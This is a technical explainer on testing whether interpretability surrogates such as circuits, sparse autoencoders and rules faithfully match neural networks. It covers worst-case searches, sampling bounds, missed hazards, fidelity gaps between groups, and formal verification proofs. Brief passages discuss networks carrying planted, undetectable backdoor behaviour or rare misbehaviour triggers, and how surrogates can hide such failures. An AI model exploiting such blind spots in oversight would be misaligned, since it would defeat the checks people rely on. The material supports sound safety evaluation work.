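|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python parameters | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Python parameters | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Some of the divergence in unmatched pairs comes from the corrupted prompt. Seven of the ten worst pairs for the Python circuit used the same function as the corrupted prompt. That function has a parameter called "file", which the circuit usually predicted. Matched pairs are a fairer test of the circuits as published, but the indirect-object circuit's maximum divergence on them is still 15 times its mean. In one matched prompt, Stephen and Jacob are at a house, and the prompt ends with "Jacob gave a necklace to". The network's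 top prediction is Stephen, but the circuit's is Jacob.

Many of the indirect-object circuit's worst failures involve romantic objects. The prompts use only eight objects, and in eight of the ten worst matched pairs listed, the object is a kiss, a necklace or a ring. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. They did not test this, and it can't explain every failure, because four of the ten worst unmatched pairs involve a basketball.

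The greater-than circuit is more robust. Even in its ten worst unmatched pairs, its top answer is the same as the network's. Someone who understood the circuit could also have predicted where it diverges most from the network. This happens when the real prompt has a late year such as 1694, which leaves few valid answers, and the corrupted prompt has a year ending in 01, which allows almost any.

### How many samples bound a percentile

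The highest divergence in a sample is not a limit on the highest that exists. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso instead give a rule for bounding a high percentile p, written as a fraction. The tester draws n independent inputs, sorts their divergences from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a safety margin and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This value is too low only if at least that many of the samples fall below the true percentile. Each does so with probability p, so

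Pr[bound holds] = Pr[ Binomial(n, p) ≤ ⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1 ] ≥ 1 − e^(−2nε²)

The exact binomial formula needs far fewer samples than the simpler expression on the right. It gives these sample sizes:

| Percentile | Margin (ε) | Confidence | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 1 percentage point | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 0.5 points | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 0.05 points | 99.9% | 31,236 |

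For example, with 1,049 samples, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of inputs have a divergence larger than the sixth-largest in the sample. Using the largest instead gives the rule of three from the previous section, so 3,000 samples are enough to bound the 99.9th percentile with 95% confidence. This bound is looser because it depends on the single worst sample.

Because each prompt appears in 1,000 of the million unmatched pairs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso treat those pairs as only 1,000 samples, which gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of one point. They drew the million matched pairs independently, so each one counts as a sample. For the indirect-object circuit, the 99.99th percentile of the matched sample is 5.34, so almost certainly at most one matched pair in 1,000 exceeds 5.34. The bound does not limit how far above 5.34 such a pair can be.

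### Shifting one property at a time

A tester can combine these methods into one search:

1. Change one property of the inputs at a time, and measure the disagreement rate for each change separately.
2. Run the network and the surrogate on a large pool of inputs, and rank the inputs by divergence.
3. Start from the worst inputs and alter them to increase the divergence further.
4. Group the failures, guess what each group has in common, and check the guess on new inputs.

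For the first step, researchers can use the explanation to choose which properties to change. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends shifts that preserve the mechanism an explanation describes but break shortcuts that could produce the same outputs. The published account of the indirect-object circuit describes heads that detect and copy names, none of which depends on the object being given. The account therefore implies that replacing a drink with a kiss should make no difference, but in the test above it did.

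Deliberately changing the prompts often makes an explanation fail, even when the task stays the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter. They found a separate circuit for each variant in up to three language models and tested it on related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs of circuits, each circuit worked on the prompts for the other's variant. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

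One of the tasks lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the network's performance on such questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. A test set with only questions about the first object would not have revealed this. In a sequence-copying task, however, circuits transferred in both directions between all nine pairs of variants.

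Fitting one circuit to a mixture of inputs can raise the score without giving a simpler explanation. When Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic with the box task, a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task, matching or beating the separate circuits. Nearly all its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it probably combined two mechanisms.

Two circuits can also have different edges without disagreeing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, using tokens that were common or rare in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but they mostly worked on each other's inputs. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance.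 So comparing edges is a poor substitute for running the surrogate on the new inputs.

The tester also has to run the surrogate exactly as its builder describes it. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including connections the circuit leaves out. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

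For surrogates built from learned features, such as sparse autoencoders and transcoders, a tester may be able to predict failures from the activations alone. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shift in the inputs, such as a change of language, can rotate the main directions of a network's activations away from those the features cover. If an activation is (3, 4) and the features cover only the first direction, the surrogate loses 4² = 16 of the activation's squared length of 3² + 4² = 25, or 64%.

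Lim and colleagues prove upper and lower limits on the average loss that depend on how far the directions have rotated. Measuring the rotation requires only unlabelled inputs. They also repair the surrogate by rotating its features towards the new directions, and report that this matches or beats retraining on the new data. But the repaired features write to different directions in the network, so their old labels may no longer describe what they do.

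### Ranking the disagreements

Ranking inputs by KL divergence can miss disagreements that matter. Geng and colleagues point out that a small change in probabilities can flip the answer when the network's top two answers are almost equally likely. A tester should therefore keep a second list of every input on which the answer changes, however small the divergence.

The ranking also depends on the type of ablation, as it did for the other circuits that Geng and colleagues edited. Among pairs of alternatives to the greater-than circuit, resampling gave the worse one the better score in 4.4% of cases. Setting activations to zero did so in 53.4%, which is no better than chance.

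Inputs that the network itself gets wrong should be tested separately. GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts, so a circuit can fail to reproduce nearly all these errors and still have high fidelity. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately for the network's right and wrong answers. With mean ablation, four circuits for this task matched the network on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong.

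The published circuit matched the network on 99.5% of the prompts the network answered correctly and 15.2% of those it answered incorrectly. Because the network is rarely wrong, the circuit's overall fidelity is about 98.8%, even though it gives the correct name on 85% of the prompts where the network fails. If the wrong name were dangerous, the circuit would fail to predict the dangerous output on each of those prompts.

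Circuits usually match a smaller share of a network's errors than of its right answers, partly because networks tend to make mistakes on close calls, which are easy to flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that were equally close calls, this gap shrank on some multiple-choice science questions, but some gap remained for every circuit they tested on the indirect-object task. One exception is a circuit for the Python task, which matched 69.4% of the network's errors and 65.6% of its right answers.

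When Zhang and colleagues increased the weight on errors to half the total while searching for a circuit, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. They recommend that researchers always report the two figures separately.

### Optimising for disagreement

Ranking can find only failures already in the pool. An optimiser makes new inputs by repeatedly altering an existing one and keeping the changes that increase the divergence. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that tiny changes to a prompt can alter a sparse autoencoder's explanation with little effect on the network's activations.

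An optimiser with too much freedom can make a good explanation appear to fail. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss this problem for their decomposition of a network's weights, where the optimiser chooses which supposedly unimportant pieces to remove. Suppose 1,000 such pieces each add either 0.01 or −0.01 to an output, in equal numbers, so they cancel out. An optimiser that removes only the negative ones changes the output by 5, although the network was not using any of these pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore want the search to penalise systematic defects, where the same removal changes the output on many inputs.

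When a tester finds a change to an input that makes the explanation fail, a similar check is to try the same change on other inputs. If it works on only one input, covering that case may not be worth complicating the explanation. But the failure still counts against a safety claim if some users would search for such an input, because they may need only one.

### Finding what the failures have in common

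A list of failures is more useful once the tester knows what the failures have in common. The simplest method is to group them by parts of the prompt, such as the object or the place, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did. Real requests rarely follow a template with such parts, so Rai and colleagues group inputs by which edges of the network matter most for each one. For the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, this method mostly separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses that need further tests.

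Zhang and colleagues added attention heads at 63 positions to the indirect-object circuit. On new prompts, the share of the network's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while its agreement with the network on right answers fell by only 0.4 points. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, with the same drop in that agreement, reproduced only 20.4% of the errors.

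They then replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as a bone, with the corresponding information for "snack". This restored the correct name in 107 of the 137 errors that the larger circuit had newly reproduced. The object therefore affects the network's choice through heads that the published circuit leaves out. This fits the failures on kisses and necklaces, but it doesn't show that romance causes them.

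Failures found by searching do not give a disagreement rate, because the tester went looking for them. To estimate how much a group of inputs adds to the overall rate, the tester can draw new inputs from the group at random and measure the disagreement rate r among them. If the group makes up a share q of the inputs in use, it adds q × r to the overall rate. The group's share of the test inputs may differ from q. Kisses appear in about one in eight of the test prompts, but probably in far fewer real sentences about giving. Harmful requests might be rare in testing but common after release.

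### What no search can rule out

A search that finds no failures is good evidence only against the kinds of failure it could have found. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no feasible amount of testing will uncover. A surrogate could match the network in every test and still miss that behaviour. A claim about every input therefore needs either a proof that covers the whole domain or a reason to trust whoever trained the network. Without either, the claim should cover only the kinds of input that were searched.

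## Sorting disagreements by direction, severity and place

Random tests and deliberate searches both produce a list of disagreements. A fidelity figure counts every disagreement equally, although many may be irrelevant to a safety claim and a few may refute it.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

To tell them apart, the tester can reduce each output to safe or unsafe:

| | Surrogate predicts safe | Surrogate predicts unsafe |
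|---|---|---|
| **Network is safe** | Agreement | False alarm |
| **Network is unsafe** | Missed hazard | Agreement |

Comparing only whether the outputs are safe removes disagreements in which both are safe, such as the one about longbows between the chatbot and the rule that explains it. On ordinary traffic, the rule is right 90% of the time about whether the chatbot answers or refuses, but 98% of the time about whether the output is safe. The other 2% are false alarms about poison.

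The rule for transferring a failure rate from surrogate to network added the whole disagreement rate. The table gives an exact equation instead:

Pr[f unsafe] = Pr[g unsafe] + Pr[missed hazard] − Pr[false alarm]

For the chatbot, this is 7% + 0% − 2% = 5%. Leaving out the last term gives the earlier limit for harmful answers, in which only missed hazards count against the surrogate.

Suppose a developer claims that a network gives an unsafe output on at most one input in 10,000. Here are two possible results from 100,000 independent test inputs, on which the claim allows 10 unsafe outputs:

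| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 98,000 | 99,980 |
| Both unsafe | 0 | 0 |
| False alarms | 2,000 | 0 |
| Missed hazards | 0 | 20 |
| Fidelity | 98% | 99.98% |
| Unsafe outputs from the network | 0 | 20 |

In case A, the errors do not undermine the claim. The network had no unsafe outputs, so the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000. The surrogate alone can't establish the claim, because it predicts 2,000 unsafe outputs, 200 times as many as the claim allows. Someone has to check what the network did on those 2,000 inputs, which is much less work than checking all 100,000, provided a computer can confirm that the network's other outputs match the surrogate's safe ones.

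Case B has a hundredth as many disagreements, but its observed failure rate is twice the limit. This is unlikely to be bad luck, since the 95% lower confidence bound on the true rate is about 13 in 100,000, still above the limit. The test would have supported the claim with 95% confidence only if it had found four or fewer unsafe outputs.

A surrogate that predicted "safe" for every input would produce exactly the results in case B. Its fidelity is high only because hazards are rare, so a tester should also report the share of hazards the surrogate misses, which here is 100%. The published indirect-object circuit has a similar weakness, since it has high fidelity but reproduces few of GPT-2 small's errors.

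Some researchers measure errors in only one direction. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) explains the positive decisions of credit models, and counts an explanation as unfaithful if it also fits cases that get a negative decision. By this measure, LIME had false-positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33% on three datasets, while the paper's own methods had no false positives. An explanation that covers only a few of the positive decisions can also score zero, because the measure ignores errors in the other direction.

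### Weighing errors by harm

Missed hazards range from a rude reply to a working weapon recipe. If h is a score for the harm an output does, the failure bound becomes

average h(f) ≤ average h(g) + average of max(0, h(f) − h(g))

When h is 1 for unsafe outputs and 0 for safe ones, the last term is the rate of missed hazards. With finer scores, the term also includes inputs that the two-by-two table counts as agreement, such as one where the surrogate predicts a rude reply and the network gives dangerous medical advice.

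Suppose one surrogate has 20 missed hazards in 100,000 tests, each with a harm of 1, and another has two, each with a harm of 100. The second surrogate has higher fidelity, but its missed hazards cause ten times as much harm in total (200 against 20).

Random tests estimate such averages badly when the worst errors are rare. An error with a harm of 10,000 on one input in 100,000 adds 0.1 to the average, but a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it. The harm scores are also judgements, so it helps to report the number of missed hazards at each level of harm as well as the total.

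A severity measure designed for another purpose can get the direction wrong. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) considers when a surrogate can take over a network's work, and measures how much worse the surrogate's prediction is:

d = |y − g(x)| − |y − f(x)|

Here y is the right answer, and an input counts as safe if d is below a chosen tolerance. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 10 mg, the surrogate predicts 10 and the network prescribes 100. Then d = 0 − 90 = −90, so the input counts as very safe. That is correct for someone about to replace the network with the surrogate, but someone using the surrogate to show that the network is safe would miss a serious hazard.

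### Scattered and concentrated errors

Two surrogates that each disagree with a network on 1% of inputs can differ in where they do so. One might disagree on 1% of every kind of input, while the other disagrees only on half the inputs of a kind that makes up 2% of the total. If that kind grows to 20% of the traffic, the second surrogate's disagreement rate rises to 10% while the first's stays at 1%. Concentrated disagreement is easier to deal with, though, if the tester can recognise the affected inputs, because the claim can then exclude them.

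In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested whether an auditor can find concentrated errors. They trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, and made 24 copies, each with one planted flaw. One kind of flaw lowered the predicted log-odds of a bad outcome by 1 for a subgroup of 6% to 13% of patients, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, then wrote a surrogate for each model and listed the model's problems.

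The surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, but a high R² doesn't guarantee that a surrogate includes the flaw. Suppose a model has a flaw that lowers the log-odds by 1 for 10% of patients, and a surrogate matches the model perfectly except that it leaves out this flaw. The surrogate's mean squared error is 0.1 × 1² = 0.1. If the model's log-odds have a variance of 2, the R² is 1 − 0.1/2 = 0.95, the minimum average Liu and Yang had set in advance. For those patients, the surrogate would show a sensible risk where the model's is far too low.

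Astra's lists of problems were more informative, and included the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written with knowledge of the three kinds of flaw found all 24. But 60% of Astra's 1,089 checkable reports failed a check against the model. Most of these described real but small steps in the predictions, while 15% of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

The way people use a surrogate can also concentrate its errors. Suppose a developer has 10,000 designs and picks the one with the best predicted safety score. Designs that the surrogate overrates are more likely to be picked. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that if the errors are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the score of the design chosen from N candidates is too high by at most 2σ√(ln N) on average. For 10,000 designs, this bound is about 6.1σ,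 and in some cases the average excess is at least 2.4σ. The paper also proves that a surrogate can rank the worst candidate first even when its R² is arbitrarily close to 1.

### Fidelity gaps between groups of people

When the inputs describe people, errors may fall mostly on one demographic group. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four datasets. For each, they trained a logistic regression and a neural network, and explained both with LIME, SHAP, a small decision tree and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table shows how many percentage points fidelity for the worst-off group fell below average fidelity for the neural networks.

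| Prediction | Groups | LIME | GAM | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 2 sexes | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5 races | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 sexes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | 2 races | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

No gap was above 3.7 points for the logistic regressions. SHAP had no gaps when it used all of a model's features, because it then matches the model's output by design, but gaps appeared when it used fewer. The 21.4-point gap may be somewhat inflated, because the test set had only about 2,000 law students and the worst of five groups tends to have low measured fidelity partly by chance.

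The group with the lowest fidelity isn't always the minority. In the income data, LIME's fidelity differed by 20.6 points between the sexes, but the sex with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below average. That sex must therefore make up about two-thirds of the people, because the average is closer to the larger group's value. The longer version of *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* lists the group with the lowest fidelity for 16 trees and GAMs, and in seven of them it was the majority.

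Balagopalan and colleagues could reduce the gaps but not eliminate them. They narrowed LIME's gaps on three of the four datasets by giving extra weight to examples that a first round of fitting got wrong. Balancing the groups in the trees' training data helped less consistently and in one case made the gap much larger.

Equal fidelity doesn't make a surrogate reliable for comparing groups, either. Suppose a network approves loans for 60% of men and 40% of women. A surrogate refuses a tenth of all the men, whom the network approves, and approves a tenth of all the women, whom the network refuses. Its fidelity is 90% for both sexes, but it approves 50% of each, so the 20-point gap disappears. Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general relation:

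gap(g) = gap(f) + (average error for men − average error for women)

An error is g − f and keeps its sign, so the calculation here is 20 + (−10 − 10) = 0. Judging a network's fairness from a surrogate therefore requires knowing the direction of the errors in each group.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also found gaps, which were more frequent and more severe for neural networks than for simpler models. According to *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), LIME's gaps grow when a disadvantaged group's training data overlap little with its test data, or when the model isn't given the sensitive attribute.

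Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, extended the question to language models. They compared explanations of sentences about men and women across 5,040 combinations of dataset, model, explanation method, quality measure and random seed. The difference was statistically significant in 72.4% of combinations and reached 0.2 standard deviations, a fairly low bar, in 54.8%. The task in two of the four datasets was to identify gender, so some difference is unsurprising. The quality measures also score how well an explanation picks out important words, and how simple and stable it is, so the differences aren't fidelity gaps in the sense of the table above.

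There is less evidence about how much the gaps affect people. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated an admissions officer and estimated that fidelity gaps could lead to over 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 law school applicants. But they assumed the officer would respond to explanations roughly as people did in a study of beer reviews.

### When agreement misleads

An explanation can also mislead on inputs where it agrees with the model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model that helps judges decide on bail. The model relied on race and gender, and ignored whether defendants had been in jail or had failed to appear in court. Each student saw either the model or one of three explanations of it.

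| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| None of these features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Jail and court record, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences between groups are very large. The fidelities are nearly the same, so they can't explain why trust rose from 10% to 88%. The reasons students gave mostly concerned whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent the effect. When six other students could explore several explanations of the model, including how it treated different races, only one trusted the model.

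Even a list of true facts can have this effect. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, showed 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Some participants also saw accurate but irrelevant details, such as the model's accuracy of 93.7%, which is lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass. Those who saw the most detail agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and no participant fully worked out what the model was doing.

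Agreement between the internals of two models can be just as uninformative. Chlenski and colleagues found that open language models distribute attention over a prompt very similarly, with a median r² of 0.904. But one model's attention hardly predicted how much deleting a sentence would change another's answer (0.005).

Checking fidelity group by group doesn't solve the problem. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that many surrogates can have similar fidelity but differ in how fair they make the model look. A large fidelity gap between groups can be a warning sign, but surrogates that nobody designed to mislead often have gaps too. The surrogate in the loan example has no gap, yet it hides a 20-point difference.

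*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) concludes that no explanation fitted to a finished model can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. That seems right if the only evidence is how well the explanation matches the model's outputs. An auditor who can query the model can learn more by changing only a defendant's race and checking whether the output changes, although this test won't reveal whether the model relies on a stand-in for race, such as a postcode.

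### Which claims each error damages

The five uses of an explanation are therefore vulnerable to different errors:

| Error | Claims it damages | Claims it mostly spares |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Average behaviour, because the surrogate overstates harm | Rare failures and every input, if someone checks what the surrogate flags |
| Missed hazards | Rare failures, if there are too many; every input, if there is even one | Average behaviour, if they are rare |
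| Errors concentrated in one group | Average behaviour within that group; rare failures, if the group may grow | Average behaviour overall, if the mix of inputs stays the same |
| Agreement based on the wrong features | Non-use of a feature; hypotheses about what the network relies on | Average behaviour on the inputs tested |

A claim about rare failures should set stricter limits for more severe failures. One rude reply in 10,000 may be acceptable when one weapon recipe in 10,000 is not, so a single limit for all unsafe outputs will be too strict for rude replies or too loose for weapon recipes.

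A hypothesis can benefit from concentrated errors, since they suggest what the surrogate lacks, as the indirect-object circuit's failures on kisses and necklaces did.

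## Proving a bound that includes the explanation's error

A surrogate that disagrees with a network on every input can still support a claim about how the network behaves on all inputs, but only if someone proves that the disagreements are always too small to affect the claim or always err on the safe side.

### Small errors and wide margins

Suppose a network f and its surrogate g both output a risk score, and any score above c is unsafe. Their scores never differ by more than 0.2 anywhere in some domain, and the surrogate's score always stays at least 0.5 below c. Then for every input x in the domain,

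f(x) ≤ g(x) + 0.2 ≤ (c − 0.5) + 0.2 = c − 0.3

The network's score therefore stays at least 0.3 below the threshold. The two scores might never be equal, which would make the fidelity zero, but none of the disagreements is a missed hazard. The argument works whenever the surrogate's margin is at least as large as ε, the largest error in the domain.

A small average error does not guarantee a small ε. In the stroke example, a surrogate had an R² of 0.95 but was off by 1 for a tenth of the patients, so its ε is at least 1.

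*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) bounds the error ε by joining the two networks into one that feeds each input to both and outputs the difference between their results. Verification software then computes a set containing every output the joined network can produce on the domain. The error is at most the largest difference in that set.

Xiang and Shao tried this on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five numbers about the two aircraft as input and score five possible instructions, such as "strong left". For each of 27 networks with 300 hidden neurons, they made a surrogate with 20 hidden neurons, widened the unsafe region by ε, and checked whether the surrogate's outputs could reach it.

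| Networks | Limit on the error (ε) | Result using the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 safe | 0.0013 to 0.0254 | Proved safe |
| 6 safe | 0.0369 to 0.1838 | Undecided |
| 3 unsafe | 0.0018 to 0.0067 | Undecided |

The method proved a safe network safe whenever ε was small, and never classified an unsafe network as safe. It saved at most a fifth of the verification time. Verifying all 27 networks directly took 37 minutes. Checking the surrogates took 13 seconds, but the nine undecided networks still needed direct verification, which took 30 of the 37 minutes.

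Bounding the outputs of two networks separately can greatly overstate ε. If f(x) = x and g(x) = 0.99x, with x between 0 and 10, the outputs range from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 9.9, and those ranges alone would allow a difference of 10. The actual difference, 0.01x, is at most 0.1. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, therefore track the difference through the layers. In eight of nine comparisons with other tools, their tool's median speedup was more than tenfold.

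Tracking the difference did not help them prove that two networks always choose the same class, which would mean 100% fidelity throughout the domain. They argue that this is a limit of the whole approach, not of their tool. Proving that the errors are small may be easier in practice than proving that there are none, although both problems are equally hard in the worst case and no known method is fast on every instance of either. The margin argument needs only small errors. Tracking the difference works best when the two networks have similar weights, as when one is a pruned copy of the other. It is less suited to comparing a network with a tree or a program.

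### Surrogates that err only towards false alarms

The margin argument limits errors in both directions, but only missed hazards can make a safety claim false. If g(x) ≥ f(x) for every input, proving that g never exceeds c proves the same for f, no matter how far g is above f. The pharmacist from the earlier example could use such a table to rule out overdoses by checking that all 200 entries are safe. Each entry would be an upper limit on the network's dose, though it might never equal the actual dose.

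Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build such surrogates by merging neurons. Take a network with two inputs a and b, both between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

f = 2 · ReLU(a − 2b) + 3 · ReLU(4a − b)

The merged neuron takes the larger of the two weights on each input, and its output weight is the sum of the original output weights:

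g = 5 · ReLU(4a − b)

The merged neuron is always at least as active as either of the originals, so g is never below f. At a = 1 and b = 0, where both reach their maximum, f is 14 and g is 20. If the safe limit is 25, checking g is enough to show that f is safe. If the limit is 15, g exceeds it but f does not, so the check gives a false alarm. Elboher and colleagues then run the original network on the input that caused the alarm. If the original is safe there, they split a merged neuron and check again. In the worst case, they end up verifying the original network.

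Merging works only for neurons that change the output in the same direction, so the method first splits each neuron into up to four copies. Increasing a copy's value then either always raises the output or always lowers it. For copies that lower the output, the merged neuron takes the smaller weights.

On 90 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of 20 hours each, the verifier solved 58 with merging and 35 without it. On the problems that both versions solved, merging cut the median time from almost 18 hours to 17 minutes. Another 900 easier problems asked whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. On these, merging cut the verifier's median time from 15 seconds to 0.03 seconds, but it solved only 805 problems, compared with 893 without merging.

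A one-directional surrogate can support a claim about every input without explaining the network. In the first experiment, the surrogates that settled the question averaged 385 neurons, more than the 310 in the original networks. They were easier for a computer to verify, but reading a larger network would not help anyone understand the original.

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) extends the idea to convolutional networks, which process images. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), Elboher, Isac and colleagues extend it with a surrogate that outputs a range instead of a number. The surrogate replaces the neurons it removes with an interval wide enough to cover anything they could have contributed, so its range always contains the network's output. One part of their proof shows that the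 surrogate is safe, and another shows that its range contains the network's output. A separate program can check both parts, which guards against bugs in the verifier. They describe this as work in progress and have not yet evaluated it.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

None of these surrogates requires anyone to understand the network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ask in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding how a network works can shorten a proof about it. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy is 99.92%.

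The networks solve the task by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so one can prove a network's accuracy by running it on all of them. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs that need less computation. Each proof consists of a theorem that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy, and a record of that calculation for one network. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations.

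| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check simplified inputs | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average over the numbers in the list. An average can't be worse than the worst value in it, so the network is right on a mixed list if it is right on certain simpler ones. For the list 5, 9, 20, 7, each simpler list keeps the maximum (20) and the last number (7), and fills the other places with copies of numbers from the original list, using at most one value besides 20 and 7. The proof therefore has to consider at most 64³, or 262,144, combinations of values. If the network fails on any of the simpler lists, the proof counts 5, 9, 20, 7 as an error, even though the network may get it right. Such cases help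 explain why the guarantee falls from 99.92% to 95.3%.

The shortest proofs use the explanation itself. A 64-by-64 table determines how much attention each input number receives. One pattern, that larger numbers get more attention, accounts for nearly all of the table and is about 620 times as strong as the next. The proof keeps this pattern and gives everything else the value that would most reduce the network's performance, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". Because it assumes the worst case, this method cannot make a circuit look better than it is, whereas replacing activations with zero or an average can.

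The network may still succeed on the 29.8% of inputs outside the 70.2% guarantee, but the explanation can't rule out failure on them with that much computation. An error term like the one in circuit tracing, which makes a surrogate match the network by definition, would not improve the bound, because the proof would have to use the term's worst-case value.

Knowing more about the network can improve the guarantee without extra computation. Suppose one part of a calculation contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, and concludes that the sum could be −10. Moving the shared dependence on y into one part before taking the worst case gives the correct value, 0. Without this step, the proof in the last row of the table guarantees only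 34.9%.

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, consisting of the first two in the table and 100 shorter ones. Shorter proofs used more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs that reduced the attention table to a single pattern, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose tables were closer to a single pattern. Researchers can therefore use a proof to grade an explanation, which is partly why Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend compact proofs. They mention two explanations of networks trained on the same algebraic task that both seemed valid but contradicted each other. Researchers had no good reason to prefer either one because they had no agreed way to grade explanations.

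### Why small errors add up to an empty bound

The attention table is the product of several matrices. Reducing the finished table to one pattern causes only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried simplifying each matrix separately, which takes less computation, and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. Two of their other strategies guaranteed an accuracy of 0.0003%, far below the 1.6% from guessing at random.

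Errors also grow from layer to layer. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives the general rule:

ε(layer n) ≤ K × ε(layer n − 1) + δ

Here δ is the error the surrogate adds at layer n, and K is the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a difference in its input. If every layer has δ = 0.01 and K = 2, the limits after the first six layers are 0.01, 0.03, 0.07, 0.15, 0.31 and 0.63. The limit exceeds a margin of 0.5 by the sixth layer and is above 10,000 after 20 layers.

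Real errors usually cancel to some extent. If 10,000 independent errors are each either 0.001 or −0.001, their sum is typically around 0.1, but in the worst case it is 10. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it includes a reason why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no short reason exists, and suggest that future work might settle for estimates of the typical error. Such estimates could be good enough for a claim about average behaviour, but relying on them would be risky for a network that someone may have trained to misbehave on a rare trigger, because the errors from the unexplained parts could add up on that trigger instead of cancelling.

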